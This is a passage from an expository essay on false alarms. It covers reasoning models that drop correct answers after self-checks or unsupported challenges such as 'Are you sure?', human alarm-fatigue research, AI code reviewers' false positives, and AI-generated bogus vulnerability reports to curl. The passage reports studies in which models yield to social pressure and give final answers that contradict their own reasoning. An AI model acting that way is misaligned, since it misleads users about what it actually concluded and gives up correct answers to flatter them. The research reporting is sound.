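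Checks that come after a model has stated its answer seem to change even less. Long and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues that found such checks rarely alter the final result. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for two reasoning models on mathematics problems. After its first answer, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning.

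These findings are compatible with the much higher rates of harmful overthinking, partly because the studies count different things. Forced answers can change many times before the model states an answer, and Chen and colleagues looked only at what happened after that point. Small risks also add up over a long chain. If each recheck had a 1% chance of spoiling a right answer, 30 independent rechecks would have a 26% chance of spoiling it at least once. A model could then confirm its work almost every time it checked and still lose about a quarter of its right answers, unless it later recovered some of them.

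Other experiments suggest that more or better checking can help. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the chain of reasoning just after the wrong answer and prompted the model to work out what had caused the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the answers. But the test included only wrong answers, so it can't measure how many right answers the same prompt would lead the models to change to wrong ones.

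Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, provide stronger evidence because they tested a mixture of right and wrong answers. They had noticed that models reason less when irrelevant text comes before a problem. When they put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. They then added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the shortened reasoning and let the model continue, with the Shakespeare either kept or removed.

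| Model | Shortened reasoning | After the added check, text kept | After the added check, text removed | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Gemma gained about 19 right answers when the researchers removed the text, while Qwen gained about six. The added check must have fixed more answers than it spoiled, though Rodionov and colleagues do not report the two numbers separately. They added it to unusually short reasoning in which the model had dropped many of its normal checks. The same sentence might help less, or do some harm, at the end of reasoning the model had already checked several times.

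They also found that putting irrelevant text before a problem can make a model express less doubt about the same reasoning. They took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from the same point. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time when nothing preceded the problem, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text did. Words such as "wait" and "but" also appeared about half as often with the irrelevant text. The AI critics in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study similarly became more lenient after an exchange about a different problem.

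### Recovering from a wrong turn

A false alarm does less damage if the model later detects its mistake and returns to the right answer. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) by inserting bad reasoning into a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. Some of the inserted passages were empty rambling. Others solved an unrelated question, solved a slightly altered version of the right one, or made errors that led to a wrong answer. In one example, the question asked for the value of a polynomial at 8, while the inserted reasoning evaluated a different polynomial at 6.

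The researchers first showed the same passages to the models as separate texts to judge. The larger models almost always recognised reasoning about an unrelated question. But when the passages were in their own reasoning, the models tended to continue from them. In the worst case, accuracy fell 92% from its original level. The models struggled both to recognise and to recover from errors in reasoning about the right question. These errors most resemble what follows a false alarm, such as the one that turned 220 into 198.

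Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage contained such errors or fully solved the altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

The researchers inserted the beginning of reasoning about an unrelated question, then read 30 failures by the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. In 29 of them, the model stopped to re-examine its reasoning at least once, but its checks covered only details within the unrelated problem and never flagged that it was the wrong one. Larger models were worse at recovering from these short passages, and the smallest in one family scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

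All the models were openly available and dated from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers wrote or selected the planted passages. A model might recover more easily from a mistake it made itself. Still, the results suggest that frequent rechecking won't reliably undo the effects of a false alarm, because later checks may treat the altered reasoning as correct.

### Challenges with nothing behind them

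Users can also raise false alarms. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, asked nine reasoning models from 2025 the same 700 multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge. They followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order, none of which contained evidence. Some only expressed doubt, such as "Are you sure?" Others took a rude or disappointed tone, cited an expert or the majority, or proposed a particular wrong answer.

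The table gives the share of right answers that each model changed to a wrong one at least once during the eight rounds, calculated from the published counts. It also gives the model's average accuracy over those rounds.

| Model | Right answers challenged | Changed at least once | Average accuracy under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 4.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 5.7% | 98.9% |
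| Grok-3 | 597 | 6.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13.2% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 14.2% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 16.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40.4% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 52.3% | 86.3% |

GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of reasoning, averaged 91.3%, so seven of the nine reasoning models held on to their answers better than it did. Claude 4.5 started with the most correct answers and abandoned the largest share of them, but in about half of those cases it returned to the correct answer in a later round and kept it.

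Li and colleagues sorted the 1,347 failures by cause. Half were due to "self-doubt" (338) or "social conformity" (337). The rest were due to emotional susceptibility (278), reasoning fatigue (239) or the model adopting a suggested wrong answer (155).

These numbers are weaker evidence about causes than the category names imply, because the labels largely depend on the message the model had just received. A change after "Are you sure?" or "I don't agree with you" counts as self-doubt, and one after an appeal to experts, to the majority or to a supposed agreement counts as conformity. Conformity therefore covers three of the eight messages and self-doubt two. Per message, there are 169 cases of self-doubt, 155 of suggested answers, 139 of emotional susceptibility and 112 of conformity. For each model, the number of fatigue cases matches the number of questions on which the answer kept switching,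 so these cases probably overlap with the other categories.

The distinction still helps trace where a false alarm comes from. When the user asks only "Are you sure?", any claim that the answer is wrong comes from the model, acting as a self-critic at the user's request. When the user says that most people disagree, the false alarm comes from the user and the model accepts it. Proposing a wrong answer was among the two most effective messages for every model, perhaps because it gives the model a definite answer to switch to. Appealing to expertise was the least effective for most models.

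### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

A model may abandon a correct answer when challenged, even if it finds no fault with its work. A later study, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), compared the conclusion of a model's reasoning with the answer it then gave. Asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C, between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again and concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but then answered D.

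The researchers made eight unsupported challenges to the answer for each question and examined the first time a right answer became wrong. In 50.7% of these cases on the general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still reached the right answer. The share was 50.0% on MMLU-Pro, a harder set with up to ten options, and 32% on school mathematics, where the answer is usually the last line of the calculation. GPT-4o, as an independent judge, read 100 examples of right reasoning followed by a wrong answer. It agreed about the reasoning's conclusion in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one.

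When the researchers switched off the model's reasoning, the share of wrong answers that contradicted the model's own working fell from 50.7% to 12.8% on the general-knowledge questions. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers. But switching off reasoning also made the model change its answers on 30.1% of the questions, up from 12.0%. Multiplying these figures shows that wrong answers that contradicted the working occurred on about 4% of questions without reasoning and 6% with it. Wrong answers that the working did not contradict occurred on about 26% of questions without reasoning and 6% with it. Reasoning mainly protected the model from being talked out of its conclusion, and mismatches are a large share of the wrong answers that remained.

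The cause of the mismatches is unclear. In 84% of these cases, the right letter was the most probable one just before the model wrote its answer. Li and colleagues suspect that the wrong option in the user's message influences the choice at a late stage. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so chance may also explain some of the wrong letters. Having the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning made matters worse, because reasoning under pressure tends to mention the user's option too. On the general-knowledge questions, rewriting made a correct answer wrong in 56% of the cases where it was used and corrected a wrong one in 13%.

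Counting false alarms by searching the reasoning for objections can miss these cases. The tonsil example contains no claim that C is wrong, but the model still abandons the correct answer.

### Openness to correction

The researchers in both of these studies challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. That model would be useless to a user who had found a real mistake. If a test contains only wrong answers, a model that always changes its answer will do well instead. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems by asking "Are you sure?" after both right and wrong answers.

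How seriously a model should take an objection depends on how much more often people object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would object to 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones. An objection would then raise the chance of an error from 10% to 40%, which is a good reason to check the answer again, but the original would still be more likely right than wrong. If users questioned every answer, as in these experiments, an objection would give no information about whether the answer was wrong.

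A model can also abandon a right answer when the objection comes from another model. In a debate, several models read one another's answers and may revise their own. Huang and colleagues' debate between copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than a majority vote. Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. The debate's overall scores don't show how many right answers the debaters abandoned, or whether different models would have done better.

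We should therefore judge a model's openness to correction by why it changes its answers as well as by the results. New information from the user, such as a document or a failed test, is a reason to change an answer, and so is a fresh check that finds a particular mistake. Being told that most people disagree is rarely a reason. The model's confidence is also little help in deciding when to keep an answer. When Li and colleagues measured confidence from the probability of the words in the answer, it separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

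By this standard, the change from 220 to 198 was unjustified regardless of which number was correct. The model's reason was a suspected overcount, but it didn't identify any arrangement that it had counted twice. A specific objection can also be wrong, as the one about packs of yogurt was, but the model can test it.

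## How people respond to alarms that are often wrong

Few people have time to test every flag a critic raises, so they form habits about which flags to look into and how carefully to reread the work that was not flagged. Most of the evidence about these habits comes from research on alarms in aircraft, factories and hospitals, much of it older than today's language models.

### Compliance and reliance

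Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other things while it is silent. Meyer first suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). A person using an AI critic complies by checking a flag or making the change it calls for, and relies on the critic by skipping passages it did not flag.

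Ideally, people's compliance (acting on an alarm) would depend on how often the alarms are right, and their reliance (trusting its silence) on how often the silence is right. These rates can be very different. If Claude Opus 4.7 checked a set of citations of which 2% were bad, only 11% of its flags would be right, but 99.8% of the citations it passed would be good. A reader should then doubt its flags but still trust the citations it passes.

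In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people can keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. Eight students worked unaided. The others heard spoken alerts from an automatic aid, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another and prone to misses for the third. The two imperfect aids were each right in 48 of the 80 trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

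The table shows the number of alarms and misses per student. The d′ column shows how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, with whatever help they had.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Students' d′ | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
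| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students whose aid raised false alarms but never missed a failure did worse on the gauge than students with no aid. They eventually reported 93% of the failures it announced, but they took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. They were probably checking the gauge before they believed the alarm. Misses did not weaken students' response to alarms. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds and never ignored one.

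Misses reduced reliance on the aid. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the failures it missed, and their joystick tracking suffered. False alarms seem to have reduced reliance too. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their average tracking error before any alarm was 243, compared with 182 with the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 in the other two groups. The difference between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect one was statistically significant, but the difference between the two imperfect aids was not.

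Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, and so come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also consider whether the students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because the alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. They doubt this explanation because the early looks did not make the students any faster.

Later experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no sign that false alarms reduce reliance. When the alarm was silent, and its silence was right at least 86% of the time, participants almost never overrode it, whether 10% or 50% of its alarms were correct. But the researchers had not designed the experiments to detect such an effect, and they cite others, including a 2009 experiment by Rice, that did find one. The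 evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is much more consistent. If they reduce reliance too, readers of a critic that flags too much will be less likely to act on its flags and will also waste time rechecking work that it was right to pass.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of compliance after repeated false alarms. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied it in experiments where people received three successive warnings before a shock. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz treated fear and protective behaviour as separate effects, because a person may stop feeling afraid and still take precautions, or the reverse.

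In four experiments with 256 people, Manzey and colleagues measured how the effect depends on precision. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm judged the quality of each container of product while they also did arithmetic to order supplies. The alarm always detected 80% of bad containers and falsely flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only the base rate of bad containers, from about 5% to about 82%, which raised the alarm's precision from 10% to 90%. The precision of a single AI critic would vary in a similar way if some users checked mostly good work and others mostly bad.

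In the first experiment, participants could not check an alarm. They could only send the container for reworking or let it pass. By the second half, they acted on about 16% of alarms when precision was 10% and on nearly all of them when it was 70% or more. On average, people seemed to match their response rate to the alarm's precision.

People responded very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Those who responded selectively usually did so at a rate somewhat higher than the precision. At a precision of 50%, for example, they acted on 66% of alarms.

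Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, someone who acts on a random 30% of them will be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all. The experiment fined participants equally for both kinds of mistake, so those who ignored nearly every alarm were behaving rationally, and they also had more time for the arithmetic. The same behaviour would be dangerous where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people in such jobs should have firm orders to respond to every alarm.

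Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were correct but slowed markedly when only 25% were. Many real alarms are no more reliable than that. For example, about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a survey study of the southeastern United States.

Slightly reducing false alarms may not make people more likely to follow warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. Both very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions. Lowering the rate slightly did not significantly affect compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability of freezing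 to the forecast improved both, perhaps because it let people distinguish strong warnings from weak ones.

### When people can check the alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants check with certainty whether an alarm was right by opening a heat image of the container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not do arithmetic. With this option, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%.

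People made the right decision on 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, but on only 82% when it was 70%, because they checked the less precise alarm and often trusted the more precise one without checking. Checking took time, and participants in the three groups with the least precise alarms completed an average of about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds had little effect, but giving participants another task to do at the same time had a larger one. With the second task, participants ignored most alarms when 10% were correct, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were correct, participants still checked most alarms. How busy people are may therefore matter more than how long each check takes.

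Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 real-world alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these, 47% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones, and aircraft there did not lose safe separation more often. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were following the traffic themselves and could check alerts against what they already knew. They are also trained professionals, and about half of their alerts were true, a much higher share than in many other settings.

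How well this carries over to AI critics depends on what a flag contains. A reader can quickly test a flag that includes an input on which the program supposedly fails. Many of the false alarms in Jin and Chen's study included no such input. Checking one of those means working through the program again, which may take as long as reviewing it without a critic. The checks in the plant experiments were also never wrong, whereas someone who checks an objection to a difficult proof can still be unsure afterward whether the objection is right.

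### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff can usually check an alert by examining the patient, but they are busy, and the conditions that alerts are meant to detect are often rare. One well-studied example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the records company Epic that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

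The first version of the Epic sepsis model did badly in two county emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* concludes that it failed to reach a meaningful detection rate and was about as good as random alerts at not flagging patients without sepsis. The alerts were live throughout the study, so they may have prompted doctors to order tests and antibiotics, which could have influenced the model's scores. This makes the model's errors harder to count.

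The second version of the sepsis model is considerably better at ranking patients, but most of its alerts are still false. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The study also found low precision and a heavy burden of alerts. It recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

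The number of false alerts depends on what one counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* counts both by hospital stay and by individual prediction, because the sepsis model keeps updating its score while a patient is in hospital.

| Unit counted | AUC | Precision | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | about 6 |
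| Individual prediction | 0.62 | about 4% | about 24 |

The lower row is closer to what a nurse or doctor experiences. If each alert took five minutes to dismiss, staff would spend two hours on false alerts for every true one. The researchers think this would probably be unsustainable in routine care. The same choice of what to count arises with an AI critic that comments on every step of a proof or every revision of a program. Its record may look respectable when a tester counts whole documents but much worse to the person reading its comments.

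These three studies measured the alerts, not the people receiving them, so they are stronger evidence that the conditions for alarm fatigue exist than that fatigue occurs. The plant experiments give some reason to expect fatigue, since participants with too much to do went back to ignoring alarms they could have checked. The analysts at MagicSchool faced a similar proportion of doubtful flags.

False alarms may also discourage patients. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, cite a 2003 study by Kahn and Luce that asked mammography patients to imagine a false alarm for breast cancer. These patients reported less trust, and a greater likelihood of delaying their next scan, than patients who imagined an accurate result. People may act differently after a real false alarm.

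### What people say about AI errors and what they do

Researchers who study chatbots often measure trust by asking people about it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering invented information had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a slight loss of trust and 31% a considerable loss. Some of those who reported a considerable loss had not known that models invent things, and apparently lost their trust when they saw an example during the survey. Several participants said that their trust depended on the stakes. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions outside their own knowledge but relied on it heavily for everyday purchases.

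What people say about AI is a weak guide to how they use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of its misinformation on their reasoning. The paper also describes a study in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model that the researchers had set up to give plausible falsehoods. Some of the most dependent participants hesitated over a false statement but still accepted it. A general warning that a model makes mistakes therefore seems to do little to help people judge a particular statement.

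*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. In a small preliminary study, one participant noticed that ChatGPT's statements conflicted, spent three more rounds verifying them individually, and arrived at the right answer. The inconsistency helped because the participant was willing to do the extra checking. If explanations affect error flags the same way they affect answers, a fluent explanation of a nonexistent error will make readers more likely to believe the error is real.

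People seem to think well of a chatbot that corrects itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew made a false claim, and participants then saw a correction from Drew, an expert or a webpage. They rated Drew as more credible when it corrected itself. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty, and one said, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew." Whether an outside correction came from the expert or the webpage made almost no difference.

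Drew's error was real, and none of these experiments had a chatbot retract a true statement, so the effects of false self-criticism can only be inferred. A false retraction looks exactly like a true one, so the user would probably give the chatbot the same credit for honesty at first. The user would then find the retraction persuasive and give up a correct belief.

It is harder to predict how users will react once they find out that a chatbot has withdrawn a correct answer. Su and colleagues had 349 students decide whether to close schools based on two snow forecasts. On a six-point scale, the students' trust in a forecaster averaged 3.5 after an accurate forecast and 2.4 after an inaccurate one. Disagreement between the two forecasts made no significant difference to trust overall. The researchers also cite evidence that forecasters lose some trust when they change a forecast, but much less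 than when they are wrong. A chatbot that withdraws a correct answer has done both, and the weather results suggest that being wrong would damage users' trust more than changing the answer would.

Alarm research probably applies well to people who see many flags and soon learn which were false, such as programmers who can run the code. It applies less well to somebody asking a chatbot about history or medicine, who may never learn that a retraction was false. Dixon and colleagues, by contrast, flashed the screen green or red after every trial to show students whether they had been right. Manzey and colleagues let participants practise with a buzzer that marked their mistakes, and then gave them the alarm's exact record. Without such feedback, people may be slower to start ignoring false alarms, and so believe more of them.

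### Believing a false flag

People sometimes follow a false alarm even when they have good reason to doubt it. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students knew their aid was prone to false alarms and had the gauge in front of them, but they still agreed with 35% of its false alarms, or about 11 wrong reports per student. The gauge was hard to read, and reading it under pressure may resemble reviewing someone's reasoning more than glancing at a warning light does.

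A precise alarm can also mislead, because people stop checking it. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants whose alarms were 90% precise acted on most of them without checking, and so accepted most of the false ones too. Participants whose alarms were 10% precise faced the same chance of error if they ignored them, but they checked nearly every one. The researchers suggest that people may find a mistake more forgivable when it comes from following an alarm than from ignoring one, although the experiment penalized both equally. A reviewer with the same attitude would rather change a sound paragraph than risk dismissing a correct warning.

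Something similar may have affected the contractors who agreed with about a quarter of CriticGPT's flags on "flawless" ChatGPT answers. Many of those problems were surely real, but the contractors had just read a confident account of each error, so their agreement was not independent confirmation that it existed.

Whether false flags do more harm than true ones do good depends on how often the reader was right to begin with, and the same is true when a model revises its own answers. Suppose that a critic flags 90% of a reader's wrong judgements and 15% of the right ones. Suppose also that the reader follows 93% of true flags and 35% of false ones, as Dixon and colleagues' students did, and that following a true flag always corrects the mistake. A reader who starts with 900 correct judgements out of 1,000 would wrongly abandon about 47 of them and correct about 84 mistakes. A reader who starts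 with 980 would wrongly abandon about 51 and correct about 17. The more expert reader would do better without the critic, unless the mistakes it caught were much more serious than the ones it caused.

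## False flags in code review, security reports and reference checking

Long before AI could review code, software companies had to decide how many false alarms programmers would tolerate from static analysers. These tools search a program for known patterns of mistakes without running it.

### Limits for older bug-finding tools

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to get Google's engineers to use an analyser called FindBugs. In 2006 a team listed its warnings on a dashboard, but engineers rarely used it because it was outside their normal work. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers took part in a week devoted to the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% and fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. The team then posted warnings as comments during code review, when a colleague reads a proposed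 change before it is added to the shared program. Google dropped this in 2011, partly because unhelpful warnings had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

Google set explicit limits for its later tools. It counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no positive action after seeing it. None of the warnings that stop a program from compiling may be effective false positives. Up to 10% of the warnings shown during code review may be, because developers at that stage expect imperfect feedback and weigh it before acting. They can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning, and Google disables an analyser for repairs if the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks exceeds 10%. In early 2018, developers were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times.

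This definition depends on what developers do, so it can count a correct warning as a failure. One check flagged code that passed too many values to a certain formatting function. About once a week, somebody complained that the warning was wrong. It was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the programmer had used others. The complaints stopped after the team added this explanation to the warning.

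*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Coverity's history of the analyser it has sold since 2002, gives a looser limit. It says that a false-positive share above 30% can "easily cause problems" (quoted in Pandita, 2016). Part of the problem was commercial, because an expensive tool needs a champion inside the customer's company, and that champion often has at least one enemy there who can use false warnings to embarrass them. Some users also stopped looking closely at the warnings. One developer told Guo and Engler about skipping Coverity warnings that seemed too hard to diagnose or "looked like false positives", a habit that will sometimes cause developers to miss a real bug.

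According to TechBeacon, Facebook aimed for developers to fix 70% to 80% of flagged bugs. The fix rate for one analysis rose to over 70% when Facebook moved the warnings into code review, so how useful a flag seems can depend on when developers see it.

Companies use fix rates because nobody knows how many bugs a large commercial program contains. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, from Amazon, points out that a fix rate can be low because the rule raises many false alarms or because its advice is hard to act on.

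### Comments from AI reviewers

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every change its engineers propose and, by October 2025, was running it on more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They want the expected benefit of a comment to exceed the cost of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the comment is right, S the cost that catching the bug saves, V the cost of checking the comment and F the extra damage if it is wrong. The comment is worth showing when

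*p*·S > V + (1 − *p*)·F,

which is the same as

*p* > (V + F) / (S + F).

Someone has to spend V checking a comment even when it is right, so a comment about a trivial problem needs a high chance of being right to be worth showing. Suppose that checking takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does another five minutes' worth of damage. If the bug would otherwise waste two hours, the comment needs only a 12% chance of being right. If the bug would waste 15 minutes, it needs a 75% chance. If the bug would waste five minutes, the comment isn't worth showing even when it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in the comments of a personal research notebook.

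They make the opposite choice for the critics that grade code during a model's training, accepting more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. No programmer has to read those flags or decide whether to trust them.

When OpenAI's deployed reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. By Google's definition, up to 47% of the comments are effective false positives, nearly five times its limit for code review. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Google's analysers mostly look for simple patterns and often supply a ready-made fix, while OpenAI's reviewer has to work out what a change is meant to do. Google also enforces its limit by counting clicks, which leaves out the warnings that everybody ignored. The closest OpenAI figure is that more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, so almost 20% could have been negative.

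The reviewer is often a self-critic, because it uses the same underlying model as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on its own model's work, but people who leave the writing to an agent may also care less about improving the result. We can't separate these explanations using the published figures.

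Other companies measure their reviewers in much the same way. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of its review bot's suggestions that programmers incorporated, and a second model decides which suggestions made it into the final code. The company says its average time to merge a change has fallen by 58% since it introduced the bot, but it was assessing its own product, and other things may have changed over the same period. Some incorporated suggestions may also be wrong, since a programmer in a hurry may accept a false alarm.

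### What developers report

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers, most of whom reviewed a lot of code, and analysed 2,590 survey responses from a large software company where nearly everyone had seen an AI reviewer's comments. The table shows the share of respondents who encountered each problem at least half the time.

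| Problem with AI review | Respondents |
|---|---|
| It missed important issues | 54% |
| Its comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| The author of the code did not engage with its comments | 45% |
| It nitpicked | 42% |
| It made too many comments | 39% |
| Its comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Its comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

These percentages are shares of developers, so the 35% is neither a false-alarm rate nor the share of comments that were wrong. More developers complained about misses (54%) than about inaccurate comments (35%). A company that made its reviewer more cautious to reduce inaccurate comments would risk missing more problems and annoying the larger group.

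Most developers who review other people's code still read the AI's comments. Of those who answered a question about how they respond, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% mostly ignored them. Developers whose code is being reviewed seem to be less attentive. One interviewee said the first versions of the company's review bot "were super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". Another let a review agent post comments automatically until colleagues complained that it was wordy, then ran it privately and filtered its findings before passing them on. About one in nine respondents had scaled back AI review, or seen others do so, because of complaints.

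False alarms also led developers to make correct code wrong. One developer described comments that made no sense but sounded sensible enough for code authors to follow, which introduced new problems. Newman and colleagues did not count such cases. Some developers avoided running an AI review on a colleague's work because whoever requests the review has to verify everything in it.

Despite these complaints, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with changes awaiting review, probably because people with heavy review loads are more likely to try it. Sifting through false alarms may also have used up some of the time AI saved, though the survey was not designed to test this.

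*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a smaller survey, in which the publisher LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and stands to gain if companies worry about agents checking themselves. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users, and 24% said they track nothing about code review, so many of these companies would struggle to tell whether their AI reviewer was any good.

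### Invented vulnerabilities at curl

A review bot's comments go to people who chose to install it. Maintainers of free software also receive flags from strangers, who can generate them with AI with almost no effort. The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions and has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years.

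From 2019, the curl project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them. But according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, only about 5% of that year's reports had been genuine, a much lower share than in earlier years. About a fifth were "AI slop", and Stenberg suspected that AI had helped with some of the other bad reports.

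The curl project was receiving about two reports a week, though eight arrived in one week in July. Each report took three or four of the security team's seven members between half an hour and three hours each. Most of the team worked on curl part-time and might have only three hours a week for it, so a single invented vulnerability could use up all the time a member had that week.

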